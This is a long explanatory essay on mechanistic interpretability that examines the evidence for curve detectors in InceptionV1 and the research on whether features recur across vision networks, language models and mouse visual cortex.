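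The researchers also chose easy cases. They began with early vision because it was easy to study, and with curves because they were only slightly more complex than edges. For the equivariance article, they selected curve detectors with clean weights and even spacing to make the pattern easier to see. Choosing easy cases is a sensible way to test whether any circuit is understandable, but it gives poor evidence of what proportion are. *Zoom In* made the broader claim that the typical neuron, or in some cases another direction, is understandable. The group had looked at many more neurons than it published, so readers had to take much of the evidence on trust. Distill fairly described the thread as "early stage exploratory research".

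### How the field got its name

Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability", and *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces its first public use to the Circuits thread. In *Zoom In*, the word "mechanistic" appears only in the closing note on author contributions, which says that Olah began trying in 2018 to understand the "mechanistic implementations of neurons in terms of their weights".

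Olah wanted to distinguish this work from saliency maps, the heat maps that attribution methods produce. These were the dominant interpretability method for image networks, but many researchers had stopped trusting them. Saphra and Wiegreffe quote Olah's recollection that a senior colleague at Google Brain dismissed all interpretability because of saliency maps. He hoped a different name would persuade such people to reconsider.

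The name came with a comparison to reverse engineering, in which a programmer works out what a compiled program does without seeing its source code. Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* likens a network's parameters to the compiled program and its architecture to the machine that runs it. The comparison is useful, but unlike a compiled program, a trained network never had source code written by a person, so there may be no tidy version to recover.

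Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four ways in which people now use the term:

| Sense | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Narrow technical | research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network |
| Broad technical | any research on a network's internals, such as its weights or activations |
| Narrow cultural | research by people from the mechanistic interpretability community |
| Broad cultural | all interpretability research, especially on language models |

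The clustering of NETtalk's hidden units would count as mechanistic in the broad technical sense but not the narrow one, because it describes activity without testing causes. The study of singular and plural units by Lakretz and colleagues arguably counts in the narrow technical sense, since it used ablation to show what the units did. But it falls outside the narrow cultural sense because the researchers came from the study of language processing. As an example of the odd results these social boundaries can produce, Saphra and Wiegreffe cite a popular guide that classed activation patching as mechanistic, but not the paper it credited for the technique.

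By 2016, researchers in natural language processing were publishing focused studies of how recurrent networks represent grammar. They held the first BlackboxNLP workshop on the subject in 2018, and a major language-processing conference added an interpretability track in 2020. They looked for neurons that tracked sentiment or syntax, trained classifiers to read information from activations, and argued about whether such classifiers showed anything about causation. They also found that, without careful design, these classifiers could seem to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones.

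When the Circuits researchers turned to language models in 2021, they and their followers were often unaware of this work. Many newcomers came from outside the field, drawn by concern about the risks of advanced AI, and until mid-2023 they mostly shared results on blogs, forums and chat servers. Language-processing researchers complained that the newcomers were reinventing existing tools. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that the mechanistic approach was new in computer vision, but in language it continued the work of an existing community.

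That seems broadly right, although earlier vision researchers had also studied neurons closely. Voss and colleagues instead saw the novelty in mapping the weights between hidden layers to meaningful algorithms, which they believed nobody had done before the circuits project, except in toy networks. This is a little too strong, because Lakretz and colleagues had already used such weights in 2019 to explain how unit 1150 might control their two number units.

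## Curve detectors: one family of neurons worked out in full

Ten neurons in mixed3b, the fifth layer of InceptionV1, respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each responds most to a curve at one orientation and less as the curve rotates away from that orientation. They are probably the most thoroughly studied neurons in the network.

The Circuits researchers hoped to persuade sceptics with curve detectors. Almost everyone accepted that image networks detect edges, but many researchers doubted that single neurons detect ears or faces, and curves lie somewhere in between. The training did not explicitly target curves, since ImageNet's labels are for objects and animals, not shapes.

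"This neuron detects curves" can mean several things, and the group separated four claims:

- **Causality:** curves themselves activate the neurons, not something that tends to appear alongside curves.
- **Generality:** the neurons respond to curves of many sizes, colours and textures.
- **Purity:** the neurons have no second, unrelated job.
- **Family:** the ten neurons detect rotated versions of the same thing and together cover every orientation.

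In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues offered seven kinds of evidence that the neurons detect curves. Four come from showing the neurons images: feature visualisation, dataset examples, synthetic stimuli and joint tuning. The other three come from the weights: how the network builds the neurons, how later neurons use them, and whether a person can write a working replacement. The hardest claim to establish is that the neurons respond only to curves, because they may also respond to some rare stimulus that nobody has tried.

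### Optimised images and graded photographs

Optimising an image to activate any of the ten neurons always produces a curve. Adding the diversity term, which had shown that another neuron responds to cats, foxes and cars, produces only more curves. Everything in an optimised image is there because it raised the activation, so this is good evidence for causality. It is also some evidence for purity, since the images should have shown both things if a neuron responded about equally to two. But an optimised image shows only what activates a neuron most, so the neuron could still respond weakly to something quite different.

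The images also consistently show contrasting colours on the two sides of the curve, and short lines sticking out at right angles to it, which the group named "combing". The group had no favourite explanation for combing. It might help to detect fur, or wheels and clock faces, which have spokes or markings along their rims. It might also be a side effect of how the network builds curve detectors.

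Later work gives some reason for caution about evidence from optimised images. *Don't trust your eyes* compared InceptionV1's activations for photographs of a class with its activations for optimised images of the same class. In the first two-thirds of the layers, including mixed3b, the two differed about as much as activations for photographs of unrelated classes. The test used images optimised for whole classes, not for curve neurons, so it doesn't refute the curve pictures. In a later talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah described optimised images as something like variable names. They suggest what a neuron does and give some evidence for it, but they don't prove it.

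Photographs show how a neuron behaves in ordinary use. The group did the detailed work on one neuron, 3b:379 (number 379 in mixed3b). It fires in about 11 per cent of cases, and its average total input, before ReLU removes the negative values, is about −200. Instead of looking only at the strongest activations, the researchers sampled image patches from the whole range:

| Total input to 3b:379 | Typical patches |
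|---|---|
| Strongly positive | curves much like the one in the optimised image |
| Weakly positive | curves that are too flat, slightly turned or otherwise imperfect |
| Near zero | straight lines, patches with no arc, some curves about 45 degrees off |
| Strongly negative | curves more than 45 degrees off |

This is much more informative than a page of top images, because a neuron that mixed two features could easily show only one of them at the top of the range and the other lower down. Here the patches look steadily less like the ideal curve as the input falls.

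Many of the photographs that most activate 3b:379 show clocks, however, so the group tested whether it detects clocks. A neuron's total input is a weighted sum, so multiplying each mixed3a neuron's activation by its weight gives its exact contribution. The group then optimised an image to activate the mixed3a neurons in proportion to the size of those contributions, whether positive or negative. The results showed curves, which suggests that the clocks mattered because of their round outlines.

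### Sorting 800 photographs by hand

Nick Cammarata, who did much of the detailed work on curves, also sorted more than 800 patches without seeing how strongly they activated 3b:379. He labelled each as a curve, an imperfect curve, an opposing curve (more than 45 degrees off) or unrelated. Strong activations are rare, so to include enough of them, the patches came in equal numbers from successive bands of activation.

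The labels separated cleanly by activation, but Cammarata had labeled some patches that activated the neuron "unrelated." He had trouble with faint curves, and after looking at hundreds of patches he began to see afterimages and couldn't tell whether some curves were really there. The group made attribution images for the "unrelated" patches that had activated the neuron, found subtle curves in many of them, and concluded that the neuron was sometimes better than a person at spotting curves.

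That may be right, but the argument is a bit circular. The attribution images show what activates the mixed3a neurons that feed 3b:379, and many of those neurons detect curves or lines. Curves would probably appear in these images even if the patch contained only a hint of one. All the labels come from one author, so having a second person label the same patches would have been a simpler and more convincing check.

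The usual way to score a detector is with a precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of the patches it picks out that really are curves, and recall is the share of all curves that it picks out. The group decided against this, because recall would have depended mostly on cases where the neuron hardly fired, and on mistakes in labelling them. A made-up example shows the problem. Suppose that out of 1,000 patches:

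- 10 contain clear curves, and the neuron outputs 200 for each;
- 100 contain nothing much, and it outputs 10 for each;
- 890 contain no curve, and it outputs 0.

Suppose the neuron fires on all 10 real curves in a sample, so its true recall is 100 per cent. If the person labelling the patches wrongly marks 2 per cent of the roughly 900 silent ones as curves, that adds about 18 false misses, and measured recall falls to 10/28, or 36 per cent. The drop is this large because silent patches far outnumber real curves, so even a small error rate among them produces more false misses than there are real curves.

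So the researchers asked how much each kind of patch contributes to the neuron's expected activation. This means multiplying each level of activation by how often it occurs:

contribution = activation × probability

In the example, the clear curves contribute 10 × 200 = 2,000 and the other patches 100 × 10 = 1,000, so curves supply two-thirds of the neuron's output although they make up 1 per cent of the patches. The measure makes sense because later neurons multiply the activation by a weight, so an output of 200 affects them twenty times as much as an output of 10. If anything, it understates the importance of strong activations, since max pooling passes on only the largest value in each neighbourhood.

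For the real neuron, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55 per cent of the expected activation. The group attributed the rest to labelling errors and to noisy images that made the neuron misfire. The figure is strong evidence that this neuron responds mainly to curves. But 45 per cent is a lot to attribute to error and noise, and the measurement by itself does little to show that the neuron responds only to curves.

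### Drawn curves and turned photographs

Clear curves are rare in photographs, and their angle and radius aren't labelled. The group therefore wrote a program to draw curves of varying orientation and curvature, and recorded the neurons' response to each drawing. The drawings produced activations up to 24 standard deviations above the average for photographs. They contained no objects, so the neurons don't need a clock or a wheel to respond. Changing the colour or filling in the shape made little difference, as expected if the neurons detect curves in general.

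Tightly curved drawings activated a neuron over a wider range of orientations than nearly straight ones did, because a tight curve turns through more directions within the same space. A full circle contains every curve orientation.

The neurons also respond a little to straight edges at the right angle, so they might respond to any shape with the right orientation. The researchers tested this by drawing corners. A neuron responded weakly whenever one arm of the corner lined up with its curve, and most strongly where the whole corner looked most like the curve. When the researchers rounded the corners in stages, the peak response rose at every stage. So edges and corners seem to activate the neurons because they partly resemble curves, not because the neurons detect them as a separate feature. This is some of the best evidence for purity, although it covers only the shapes the researchers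 drew.

In the same drawings, changes in orientation or curvature that a person could barely see sometimes moved the activation by several standard deviations. The group called the detectors fragile and found the same problem as early as the second layer. They had varied only these two properties, and an image has thousands of pixels that someone could adjust, so much worse cases probably exist. The detectors therefore respond to curves on average, but that description doesn't reliably predict the response to a particular curve.

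To test joint tuning, the researchers took photographs that activated one curve neuron, rotated them, and recorded all ten neurons at every angle. Each neuron's tuning curve was a smooth bump around its preferred orientation, and as one neuron's response faded, the next one's grew. Rotating a photograph also rotates everything else in it, so this test alone can't show that the neurons are responding to the curve. The drawings address that problem, and the photographs show that the pattern isn't limited to clean drawings. Olah and colleagues thank the neuroscientist Brian Wandell for pressing them to consider tuning curves and families of neurons.

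Plotting the ten tuning curves around a circle gives a radial tuning curve, in which distance from the centre shows the strength of the response. Other researchers have since adopted these plots, as in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), which uses them for curve detectors in a newer type of image network. There is strong evidence that the ten neurons are rotated versions of one another, but they do not cover every orientation. The plot for mixed3b has two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom, where none of the ten responds strongly. The group pointed to "double curve" neurons, which respond to curves at two different orientations and help fill the gaps. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* later found features spread across several neurons that also fill some of them.

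### How the network builds a curve detector

In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues traced how earlier layers build the curve detectors. Gabor filters feed simple line detectors, which feed better line detectors and small curve detectors, and these feed the curve detectors in mixed3b. The circuit has around 50,000 parameters, but the same pattern recurs throughout. A neuron that detects a longer shape has positive weights from neurons that detect shorter pieces, at the positions where those pieces would lie along the shape.

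The link between the early curve detectors in mixed3a and the full ones in mixed3b is the easiest to picture. The 5×5 grid of weights between two neurons with the same orientation contains a curve of positive numbers, with small negative numbers or zeros around it. At each point along the curve, the later neuron gets excitation if the earlier one has found a "tangent curve" there, a smaller curve running along the larger one. Here is a simplified 3×3 version for a neuron that detects arches, next to the grid for a neuron that detects the same curve after a quarter turn clockwise:

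```
arch          quarter turn
1  2  1        0  1  1
1  0  1        0  0  2
0  0  0        0  1  1
```

Suppose the arch neuron has a bias of −2, and a large arch activates the early arch detector at 1 in the top middle position, 0.8 in each top corner and 0.5 at each side. The total is 2 + 1.6 + 1 − 2 = 2.6, so the neuron fires. A straight line along the top might activate the early detector at only 0.3 in each of the three top positions. The total is then 1.2 − 2 = −0.8, so the neuron stays off.

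Early detectors for the opposite orientation inhibit the later neuron at every point along its curve. This probably corrects for what the group called "echoes", the weak responses of curve detectors in earlier layers to curves turned by 180 degrees. Suppose an upside-down arch activates its own early detector at 1 and, through an echo, the early arch detector at 0.2. If the arch neuron's weights at that point are −2 for the first detector and 2 for the second, it receives 0.4 − 2 = −1.6 and does not fire. The curve detectors in mixed3b have no echoes.

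The weights also vary with smaller differences in angle. If the earlier detector is slightly out of line with the later one, its positive weights are often stronger on the side of the curve it matches better. For instance, an earlier detector tilted a little to the left would have its largest weights on the left side of the arch.

### Equivariance

The two grids above contain the same numbers, turned by 90 degrees. In InceptionV1 the weights rotate with the orientation of the neuron in roughly this way, and this is the standard example of equivariance in a trained network. In their article on the subject, Olah and colleagues use the mathematical definition:

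f(g·x) = g·f(x)

Here x is an image centred on some point, f(x) is the list of the ten curve neurons' activations at that point, and g is a rotation. On the left, g turns the image, and on the right, it moves the activations along the list.

If the ten neurons were evenly spaced, they would be 36 degrees apart. If a curve then gave the activations (0, 0.4, 1, 0.4, 0, …), turning the image by 36 degrees should shift the same values one place along, to (0, 0, 0.4, 1, 0.4, …). Joint tuning tests this directly. The real neurons have uneven spacing and gaps, so the pattern holds only approximately.

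The network learned this rotational symmetry during training, since convolution guarantees the same behaviour at every position but not at every rotation. The neurons that feed the curve detectors also come in rotated families, and accounting for the symmetry across all the families reduces what has to be explained by a factor of about fifty. The symmetry has a shorter cycle for other shapes, such as lines, whose detectors repeat every 180 degrees because a line looks the same after half a turn.

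The weights are useful evidence that curve detectors respond only to curves, because a second function would need its own connections. Olah and colleagues saw no sign of one, but they acknowledged many smaller weights whose role they did not understand. A rare secondary response could depend on those weights. In *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022) raised the same issue about the car circuit in *Zoom In*, asking what justified leaving out every other connection to the car neuron. They then measured how well a reduced circuit reproduces a neuron's activations, a check that later became routine.

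### What later neurons do with curves

The neurons that take input from the curve detectors respond to things such as circles, spirals and curved surfaces. A circle detector has positive weights from curve detectors at the positions where their curves would appear in a circle, such as an arch at the top and an upside-down arch at the bottom. The network also has detectors for what the group called an evolute, a shape in which each curve is turned to face away from the middle. The same arrangement appears at several sizes. Small curve detectors feed a small circle detector in mixed3a, and large ones feed a large circle detector in mixed4a.

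Lehky and Sejnowski had shown why this kind of evidence matters when they found units that looked like bar detectors but helped to measure shading. If 3b:379 were a clock detector, it would be odd for the network to use it to detect one section of a spiral.

Hamblin and colleagues independently tested how a circle detector uses its parts, though in a different network, AlexNet. They measured how a neuron that responds to concentric circles reacted to quarter-circle arcs of different sizes and angles. It responded positively to most of them. Right-angled corners of the same sizes inhibited it, which would help prevent it from responding to squares. They then removed every connection that contributed little to the neuron's response to one particular arc. The reduced circuit still responded to arcs of other sizes at that angle, but no longer to arcs at other angles. Reduced circuits for two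 different angles shared less than a tenth of their connections. We would expect these results if the network assembles a circle from separate detectors for each part.

Evidence from later neurons depends on describing those neurons correctly, which is sometimes hard. Neuron 406 in mixed4a looks like a detector for upward-facing curves that also responds, for no obvious reason, at two other orientations. In photographs, it responds to the rims of cups and pans seen from an angle. The group thought it was better described as detecting a tilted circle in three dimensions, but acknowledged that this was partly a matter of judgement.

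The weights make it very likely that circle detectors use the curve detectors, but they do not show how much InceptionV1's final answers depend on these ten neurons. None of the seven kinds of evidence that Olah and colleagues list involves switching off the curve detectors to see which photographs the network then gets wrong.

### Writing the weights by hand

The most unusual evidence is a curve detector built without training. Olah built the first version, and Cammarata extended it. A small Python program set the weights of hundreds of neurons across five layers, following the design that the researchers had found in InceptionV1. In his 2020 talk, Olah called this a "clean room reimplementation", a software term for writing your own version of a program from knowledge of what it does, without copying its code.

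The researchers then compared the two sets of neurons on drawn curves. *Curve Circuits* shows that the handmade neurons responded much like the natural ones across a range of radii and orientations. Producing working weights from the idea alone is a much harder test of an explanation than looking at a diagram of weights and feeling that it makes sense. If the account had left out something essential to detecting curves, the handmade neurons would have failed.

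Colours and textures disrupted the artificial curve detectors more than the originals. The researchers had therefore explained more fully how the network detects the shape of a curve than how it ignores everything else. Some of the small weights that nobody understood may help it ignore those other features, though this is a guess. Two networks can give similar responses by different means, so the comparison would be weak evidence about InceptionV1 if the design had not come from InceptionV1's weights.

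The group expected to understand the curve family in a week but spent months on it. They said they had understood the basics at first glance, and that an optimised image and some photographs would be enough for most families. The months of work confirmed their first impression, which is encouraging, but a first impression of a messier neuron may be less reliable.

### Ten detectors or one continuous curve

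A later analysis suggests that the ten neurons may not be the most natural way to divide up what the layer represents. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026), which Cammarata co-authored, looked for groups of directions in InceptionV1's activations instead of single neurons or single directions. One group stayed active for curves at every orientation, including orientations in the gaps between those the neurons detect.

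They drew curves at every angle and recorded the activity in this group. The activity traced a closed loop, returning to its starting point after a full turn. They broke the loop into waves that repeat once, twice, three times or more per turn. The first accounted for 59 per cent of the variation, the second for 18 per cent and the third for 12 per cent.

The first wave alone is enough to show how ten detectors could come from one representation. It amounts to two numbers, cos θ and sin θ. A neuron with preferred orientation φ could combine them like this:

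activation = max(0, cos φ × cos θ + sin φ × sin θ − 0.7)

The first two terms add up to cos(θ − φ), which is above 0.7 only when the curve is within about 45 degrees of φ. Choosing ten values of φ gives ten curve detectors, all computed from the same two numbers. If the chosen values leave a gap, no neuron responds to curves in that range, but the two numbers still give the exact orientation of those curves. The second wave stays the same when a curve is rotated by 180 degrees, and Fel and colleagues use it to explain why some families of neurons repeat every 180 degrees.

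Their method assumes that features can have this kind of internal shape, so it was more likely to find one than a method that looks for single directions. They also allowed the group up to 16 dimensions, although the result was far from chance when compared with a random baseline. None of this contradicts the experiments on the ten neurons, which do respond to curves as described. But the ten detectors catalogued separately may be parts of a single, continuous feature.

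## Whether the same features appear in other networks and in brains

If curve detectors existed only in InceptionV1, the months of work on them would be worth much less. Olah and colleagues hoped that, if universality held in its strongest sense, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" and reuse it across networks. If universality mostly failed, researchers would have to focus on a few important networks and hope that those networks stopped changing every year.

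### Matching neurons between networks

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, made the first systematic attempt to match the neurons of large networks. They trained four networks on ImageNet, all with nearly the same design as AlexNet. The networks differed only in their random starting weights, and their accuracy was almost identical. For each neuron in one network, Li and colleagues computed how strongly its activations correlated with those of every neuron in the same layer of another network, and picked the best match. This is the share of neurons whose best match had a correlation of 0.5 or less:

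| Convolutional layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons without a match (%) | 17 | 37 | 63 | 92 | 75 |

Some neurons had almost perfect counterparts. But 0.5 is not a demanding threshold, and in the later layers most neurons failed to reach it.

Two networks may also divide the same information among their neurons differently. If one used six neurons to represent faces and the other used five, a one-to-one matching would leave one of the six without a partner. Li and colleagues therefore tried to predict each neuron from a weighted sum of neurons in the other network, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. The predictions used an average of 4.7 neurons in the first layer and 2.5 in the second. Li and colleagues concluded that different networks learn the same small groups of directions but not the same individual neurons. The evidence comes mainly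 from the first two layers. In the other three, the predictions were poor even without the penalty, and they did not fully understand why.

Correlations can also overstate how similar two neurons are. Olah and colleagues gave the example of a fur detector and a dog-body detector. Suppose 100 of 1,000 photographs show dogs and another 20 show fur without a dog. If each detector is either on or off and makes no mistakes, the correlation between them is about 0.90, even though they detect different things.

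Matching individual neurons can just as easily miss features that two networks share. Suppose one network has separate neurons for eight unrelated features, and each neuron in the other network is an equal mixture of all eight. Every correlation between the two sets of neurons is then about 1/√8, or 0.35, so no neuron has a match, although both layers may contain exactly the same information.

For these reasons, Olah and colleagues wanted researchers to characterise a feature thoroughly and then show that the same feature, rather than a merely correlated one, forms in many networks. To show that circuits also recur, researchers would have to find matching features in several layers, connected by the same pattern of weights.

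### High-low frequency detectors

Schubert and colleagues (2021) partly met this standard in *High-Low Frequency Detectors*. They studied the fifteen neurons in mixed3a that respond to a change from fine detail to blur. Photographs that strongly activate one of these neurons include one of a hummingbird's tiny head feathers against a blurred background. Others show a change of texture without an object boundary, such as the brushed metal of an MP3 player next to its shiny screen.

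Researchers tested the neurons on generated images with a fine pattern on one side and a coarse pattern on the other, varying the angle of the dividing line and the ratio between the two patterns' frequencies. Each neuron responded to a limited range of angles, and together the fifteen neurons covered the full circle.

The weights show that InceptionV1 builds such a neuron mainly by placing detectors for fine and coarse texture side by side, rather than from earlier neurons that already respond to a contrast at a particular angle. For a detector that prefers fine detail on the left, one group of earlier neurons excites it on the left and inhibits it on the right, and a second group does the reverse. The same two groups feed every detector in the family.

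Schubert and colleagues checked this grouping with a form of non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which approximates a large table of weights with a few simple products. With two groups, the approximation is:

weight from channel c at position p ≈ h(c) × s(p) + l(c) × t(p)

The numbers h and l give each channel's share in the two groups and cannot be negative. The numbers s and t describe the spatial layout and can have either sign. Here is a toy detector with two positions and four input channels:

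| Position | Mesh | Gravel | Sky | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 4 | 2 | −3 | −3 |
| Right | −4 | −2 | 3 | 3 |

Setting h = (2, 1, 0, 0), l = (0, 0, 1, 1), s = (2, −2) and t = (−3, 3) reproduces all eight weights. A detector for the opposite direction would have the same h and l, with the signs of s and t reversed.

In InceptionV1, one group responded to high frequencies and the other to low ones. When Schubert and colleagues tested each group with images of a single frequency, its response depended on the frequency and hardly at all on the angle. They noted that the factors may be so clean partly because InceptionV1's bottleneck between these layers already forces the weights into a similar form, but they found similar factors in networks without this bottleneck.

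Boundary detectors in the next layer, mixed3b, use these neurons the most. Eight of the 20 mixed3b neurons with the largest weights from the family help detect boundaries. Some neurons also use inhibition from the family to detect that an object continues without a break.

Schubert and colleagues found the detectors in three other networks: AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50. In all four networks, the detectors lie between 29 and 33 per cent of the way through the layers. Using NMF, they also found a high-frequency group and a low-frequency group, arranged on opposite sides, in AlexNet, a version of InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50. This similar wiring is better evidence of a shared feature than the similar depth, because AlexNet has so few layers that moving the detectors by just one would change its percentage a lot. Two unrelated features could also correlate by accident, but they would be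 unlikely to have such similar circuits too.

All of these networks are convolutional and were trained on photographs. An AlexNet trained on places instead of objects had some candidate detectors, but Schubert and colleagues showed them in only three orientations. They also suggested that one could invent a set of training images that would not produce the detectors.

### A similar feature in mouse visual cortex

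Olah and colleagues had suggested a harder test of universality. They wrote that it would be extremely strong evidence if artificial networks could predict a previously unknown feature that researchers then found in brains. Some neuroscientists had told them that high-low frequency detectors might be a candidate. Six years later, *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (Ding, Tran and colleagues, 2026) described mouse neurons that resemble these detectors.

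Their method combined optimised images with recordings from living animals:

1. They showed 5,100 photographs to an awake mouse while recording thousands of neurons in its primary visual cortex.
2. Overnight, they trained convolutional networks to predict each neuron's response to any image.
3. They used this model to compute the image that should excite a neuron most. They then computed 20 further images that differed from one another as much as possible, each with a predicted response of at least 85 per cent of the maximum.
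4. The next day, they showed these images to the same neurons.

Step 3 resembles the diversity term in *Feature Visualization*. For many of the mouse neurons, the varied images had the same fixed pattern in one part of the receptive field and different pieces of the same texture in the other. Such a neuron fits neither of Hubel and Wiesel's two classes, because its response depends on exact position in only one part of its field.

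The comparison with the artificial detectors rests on two kinds of evidence:

| Measured in living mice | Computed in the model |
|---|---|
| The varied images evoked 75% of the response to the best image (predicted: 85%). | 76.5% of neurons preferred higher frequencies in the part that accepts shifted texture. |
| Images built from a fixed part and a texture part evoked 86% of the response to the varied images. | With gratings in place of objects and backgrounds, 99.1% of neurons responded most to an image containing a boundary. |
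| Images made entirely of shifted texture evoked only 31%. | For 39.2%, the two sides of that boundary differed only in frequency. |

The animal experiments are good evidence for the two-part structure. Blanking the fixed part of a neuron's best image reduced its response to 74 per cent, and blanking the texture part reduced it to 33 per cent. Alexander Ecker says the predicted images are "not fantasies of our AI model" in *How mice see* (2026), the University of Göttingen's press release about the study.

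The evidence for a preference for a difference in frequency, which matters most for the comparison, depends much more on the model, because Ding and colleagues did not vary frequency separately in the animals. Even in the model, the median correlation between frequency and predicted response to natural images was weak, at 0.09 in the texture part and −0.14 in the fixed part. Still, the model had predicted responses to the optimised images well, which makes its other predictions more credible.

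Ding and colleagues say that the two-part structure "closely parallels" the artificial detectors and may be common to biological and artificial vision. The two do resemble each other, but an artificial high-low frequency detector doesn't need a fixed pattern on one side. The wiring behind the biological structure is also largely unknown. In a separate dataset of reconstructed connections, neurons tended to tolerate more variation in the image than the neurons that gave them input, much as Hubel and Wiesel had proposed for complex cells. But the data came from only 19 input neurons, and Ding and colleagues left it to later work to explain how several inputs combine to produce the two-part structure.

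The mouse result therefore makes it more likely that natural images favour this kind of feature in very different visual systems. It falls short of the test that Olah and colleagues had in mind, and it provides little evidence about features in later layers, where Li and colleagues had found few matches.

### Multimodal neurons in CLIP

The best-known parallel for more abstract features comes from the human brain, where Quiroga and colleagues reported in 2005 that some neurons responded to particular people in very different kinds of image. One responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, drawings of her and her written name.

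In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Goh, Olah and colleagues found similar neurons in CLIP, a system OpenAI trained to match internet images with their captions. One neuron in its image network responded to people in Spider-Man costumes, comic-book drawings of the character, real spiders and pictures of the word "spider". By comparison, an InceptionV1 neuron for faces responded to photographs but hardly to drawings or text.

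Goh and colleagues sampled 50 neurons from the last convolutional layer and classed 76 per cent as interpretable and another 18 per cent as polysemantic but with interpretable parts. They labelled about 650 images that activated a Donald Trump neuron to different degrees. Over 90 per cent of the images that activated it by more than 30 standard deviations were related to Trump. The neuron also responded more weakly to associates such as Mike Pence.

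OpenAI's researchers found multimodal neurons in CLIP models of several sizes, but Trump was the only person they found a neuron for in every model. Which people get a neuron depends partly on chance, and most of the people CLIP can recognise have none. Similarly, OpenAI's summary of the research, *multimodal neurons*, says that CLIP can often tell that a photograph shows San Francisco, yet the researchers found no San Francisco neuron. Networks can evidently share an ability, and even a type of neuron, without having the same individual neurons.

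CLIP's training on captions is a likely reason it has such neurons. A photograph and a cartoon of Spider-Man look different but often have similar captions, so training CLIP to match images with captions rewards it for treating them alike. Goh and colleagues avoided the term "concept neurons", which neuroscientists sometimes use for the human cells, because it might lead people to read too much into the artificial ones. They compared the artificial neurons to topics in a language model, which cover a range of associated things.

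*Multimodal neural networks better explain multivoxel patterns in the hippocampus* (2021) compared CLIP and other networks with brain scans of the human hippocampus, and found that multimodality was a key factor in how well a network explained the scans. This supports a broad similarity, but each point in a brain scan averages over many cells, so the result can't show that an individual CLIP neuron has a human counterpart.

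### Universal neurons in GPT-2

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) repeated Li and colleagues' matching experiment on language models at a much larger scale. It compared five GPT-2 medium models trained on the same data from different starting weights, using activations on 100 million tokens (words or parts of words). Each neuron could match a neuron in any layer of the other models.

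With so many candidates, some will correlate by chance. Gurnee and colleagues therefore also measured each neuron's best correlation with random mixtures of the neurons in a layer, and subtracted it:

excess correlation = average best match among neurons − average best match among random mixtures

A neuron whose best matches average 0.8 in the other four models and 0.2 among the mixtures has an excess correlation of 0.6. Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in one GPT-2 medium model, about 1.3 per cent, met this threshold. The share was similar in Pythia-160M and was 4.2 per cent in GPT-2 small.

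These figures are low for models that share a design and training data. Gurnee and colleagues had chosen these conditions to be as favourable as possible. They acknowledged that the threshold had no principled basis, and a lower one would give a higher share. They took the result as further evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for explaining most of what a network does.

The few universal neurons were unusually easy to interpret. They were usually inactive but occasionally very active, as one would expect of neurons that each detect one specific thing. Some responded to a particular word, others to a comma just before the current token or to medical text. For 18 of the 26 letters, a universal neuron responded most to the letter itself and less strongly to tokens beginning with it. Looking for neurons that recur is therefore a useful way to find interpretable ones, though it leaves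 out nearly 99 per cent of the network's neurons.

The models were more alike in how their neurons affected the output. From about halfway through, all five had increasing numbers of neurons that raised the probability of a set of related tokens, such as years between 1700 and 2050. Near the end, neurons that lowered the probability of such sets became much more common. Gurnee and colleagues found largely the same pattern in five Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. So similar kinds of neuron can appear at similar depths even when few individual neurons match across models.

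### Tests on whole layers and learned features

Barez and colleagues distinguish weak universality, in which networks share algorithms or patterns of computation, from strong universality, in which their internal representations converge. They find better support for the weak form, although networks trained on the same arithmetic task can learn different algorithms. Most evidence for strong universality comes from scores of how similar two networks' representations are, and recent studies have found these results fragile.

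One version of the strong claim, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis (Huh et al., 2024), is that networks are converging on a common statistical model of reality, even when some learn from images and others from text. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that making networks wider or deeper can by itself raise similarity scores. Correcting for this removed most of the apparent convergence in overall structure. The networks still matched in which inputs they placed close together, but not in how close.

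Even this agreement depends on how researchers measure it. They usually list the k inputs that each network represents as most similar to a given input, and count how many are on both lists. If k is 10 and the lists share four inputs, the overlap is 0.4. According to *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), Koepke and colleagues found that the overlap between vision and language models fell sharply when they used more inputs and kept k fixed, but stayed stable when they increased k in proportion. The networks may therefore both group pictures of dogs together but differ in which dogs they represent as most alike.

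A single similarity score also doesn't show what the networks have in common. To find this out, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, compared 162 vision networks using 22,248 photographs of objects. For each network, they calculated how similar its final internal representations were for every pair of photographs, then used a form of NMF to break the resulting table into 50 dimensions. For example, one dimension might have high values for all photographs of food. They then scored how consistently each dimension reappeared in the other networks, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match.

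Universality scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Repeated analyses of the same network scored only about 0.84 against each other, so the most universal dimensions reached 64 per cent of the realistic maximum. People who looked at the photographs with the highest values on each dimension found no clear theme in 78 per cent of the least universal dimensions and 4 per cent of the most universal ones. Most of the universal dimensions grouped photographs by the kind of object they showed. Networks with a larger number of universal dimensions better predicted activity in a visual area of the macaque brain and people's judgments of similarity. Neither the networks' design nor their training data, size or accuracy explained which dimensions were universal.

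This is probably the best evidence so far that networks share meaningful features beyond early vision. But dimensions found in only a few networks contributed as much to a network's similarity structure as universal ones did, so a catalogue of shared features would leave out much of what each network represents. The dimensions describe which photographs a network represents as similar, and two networks could produce the same similarities with different circuits.

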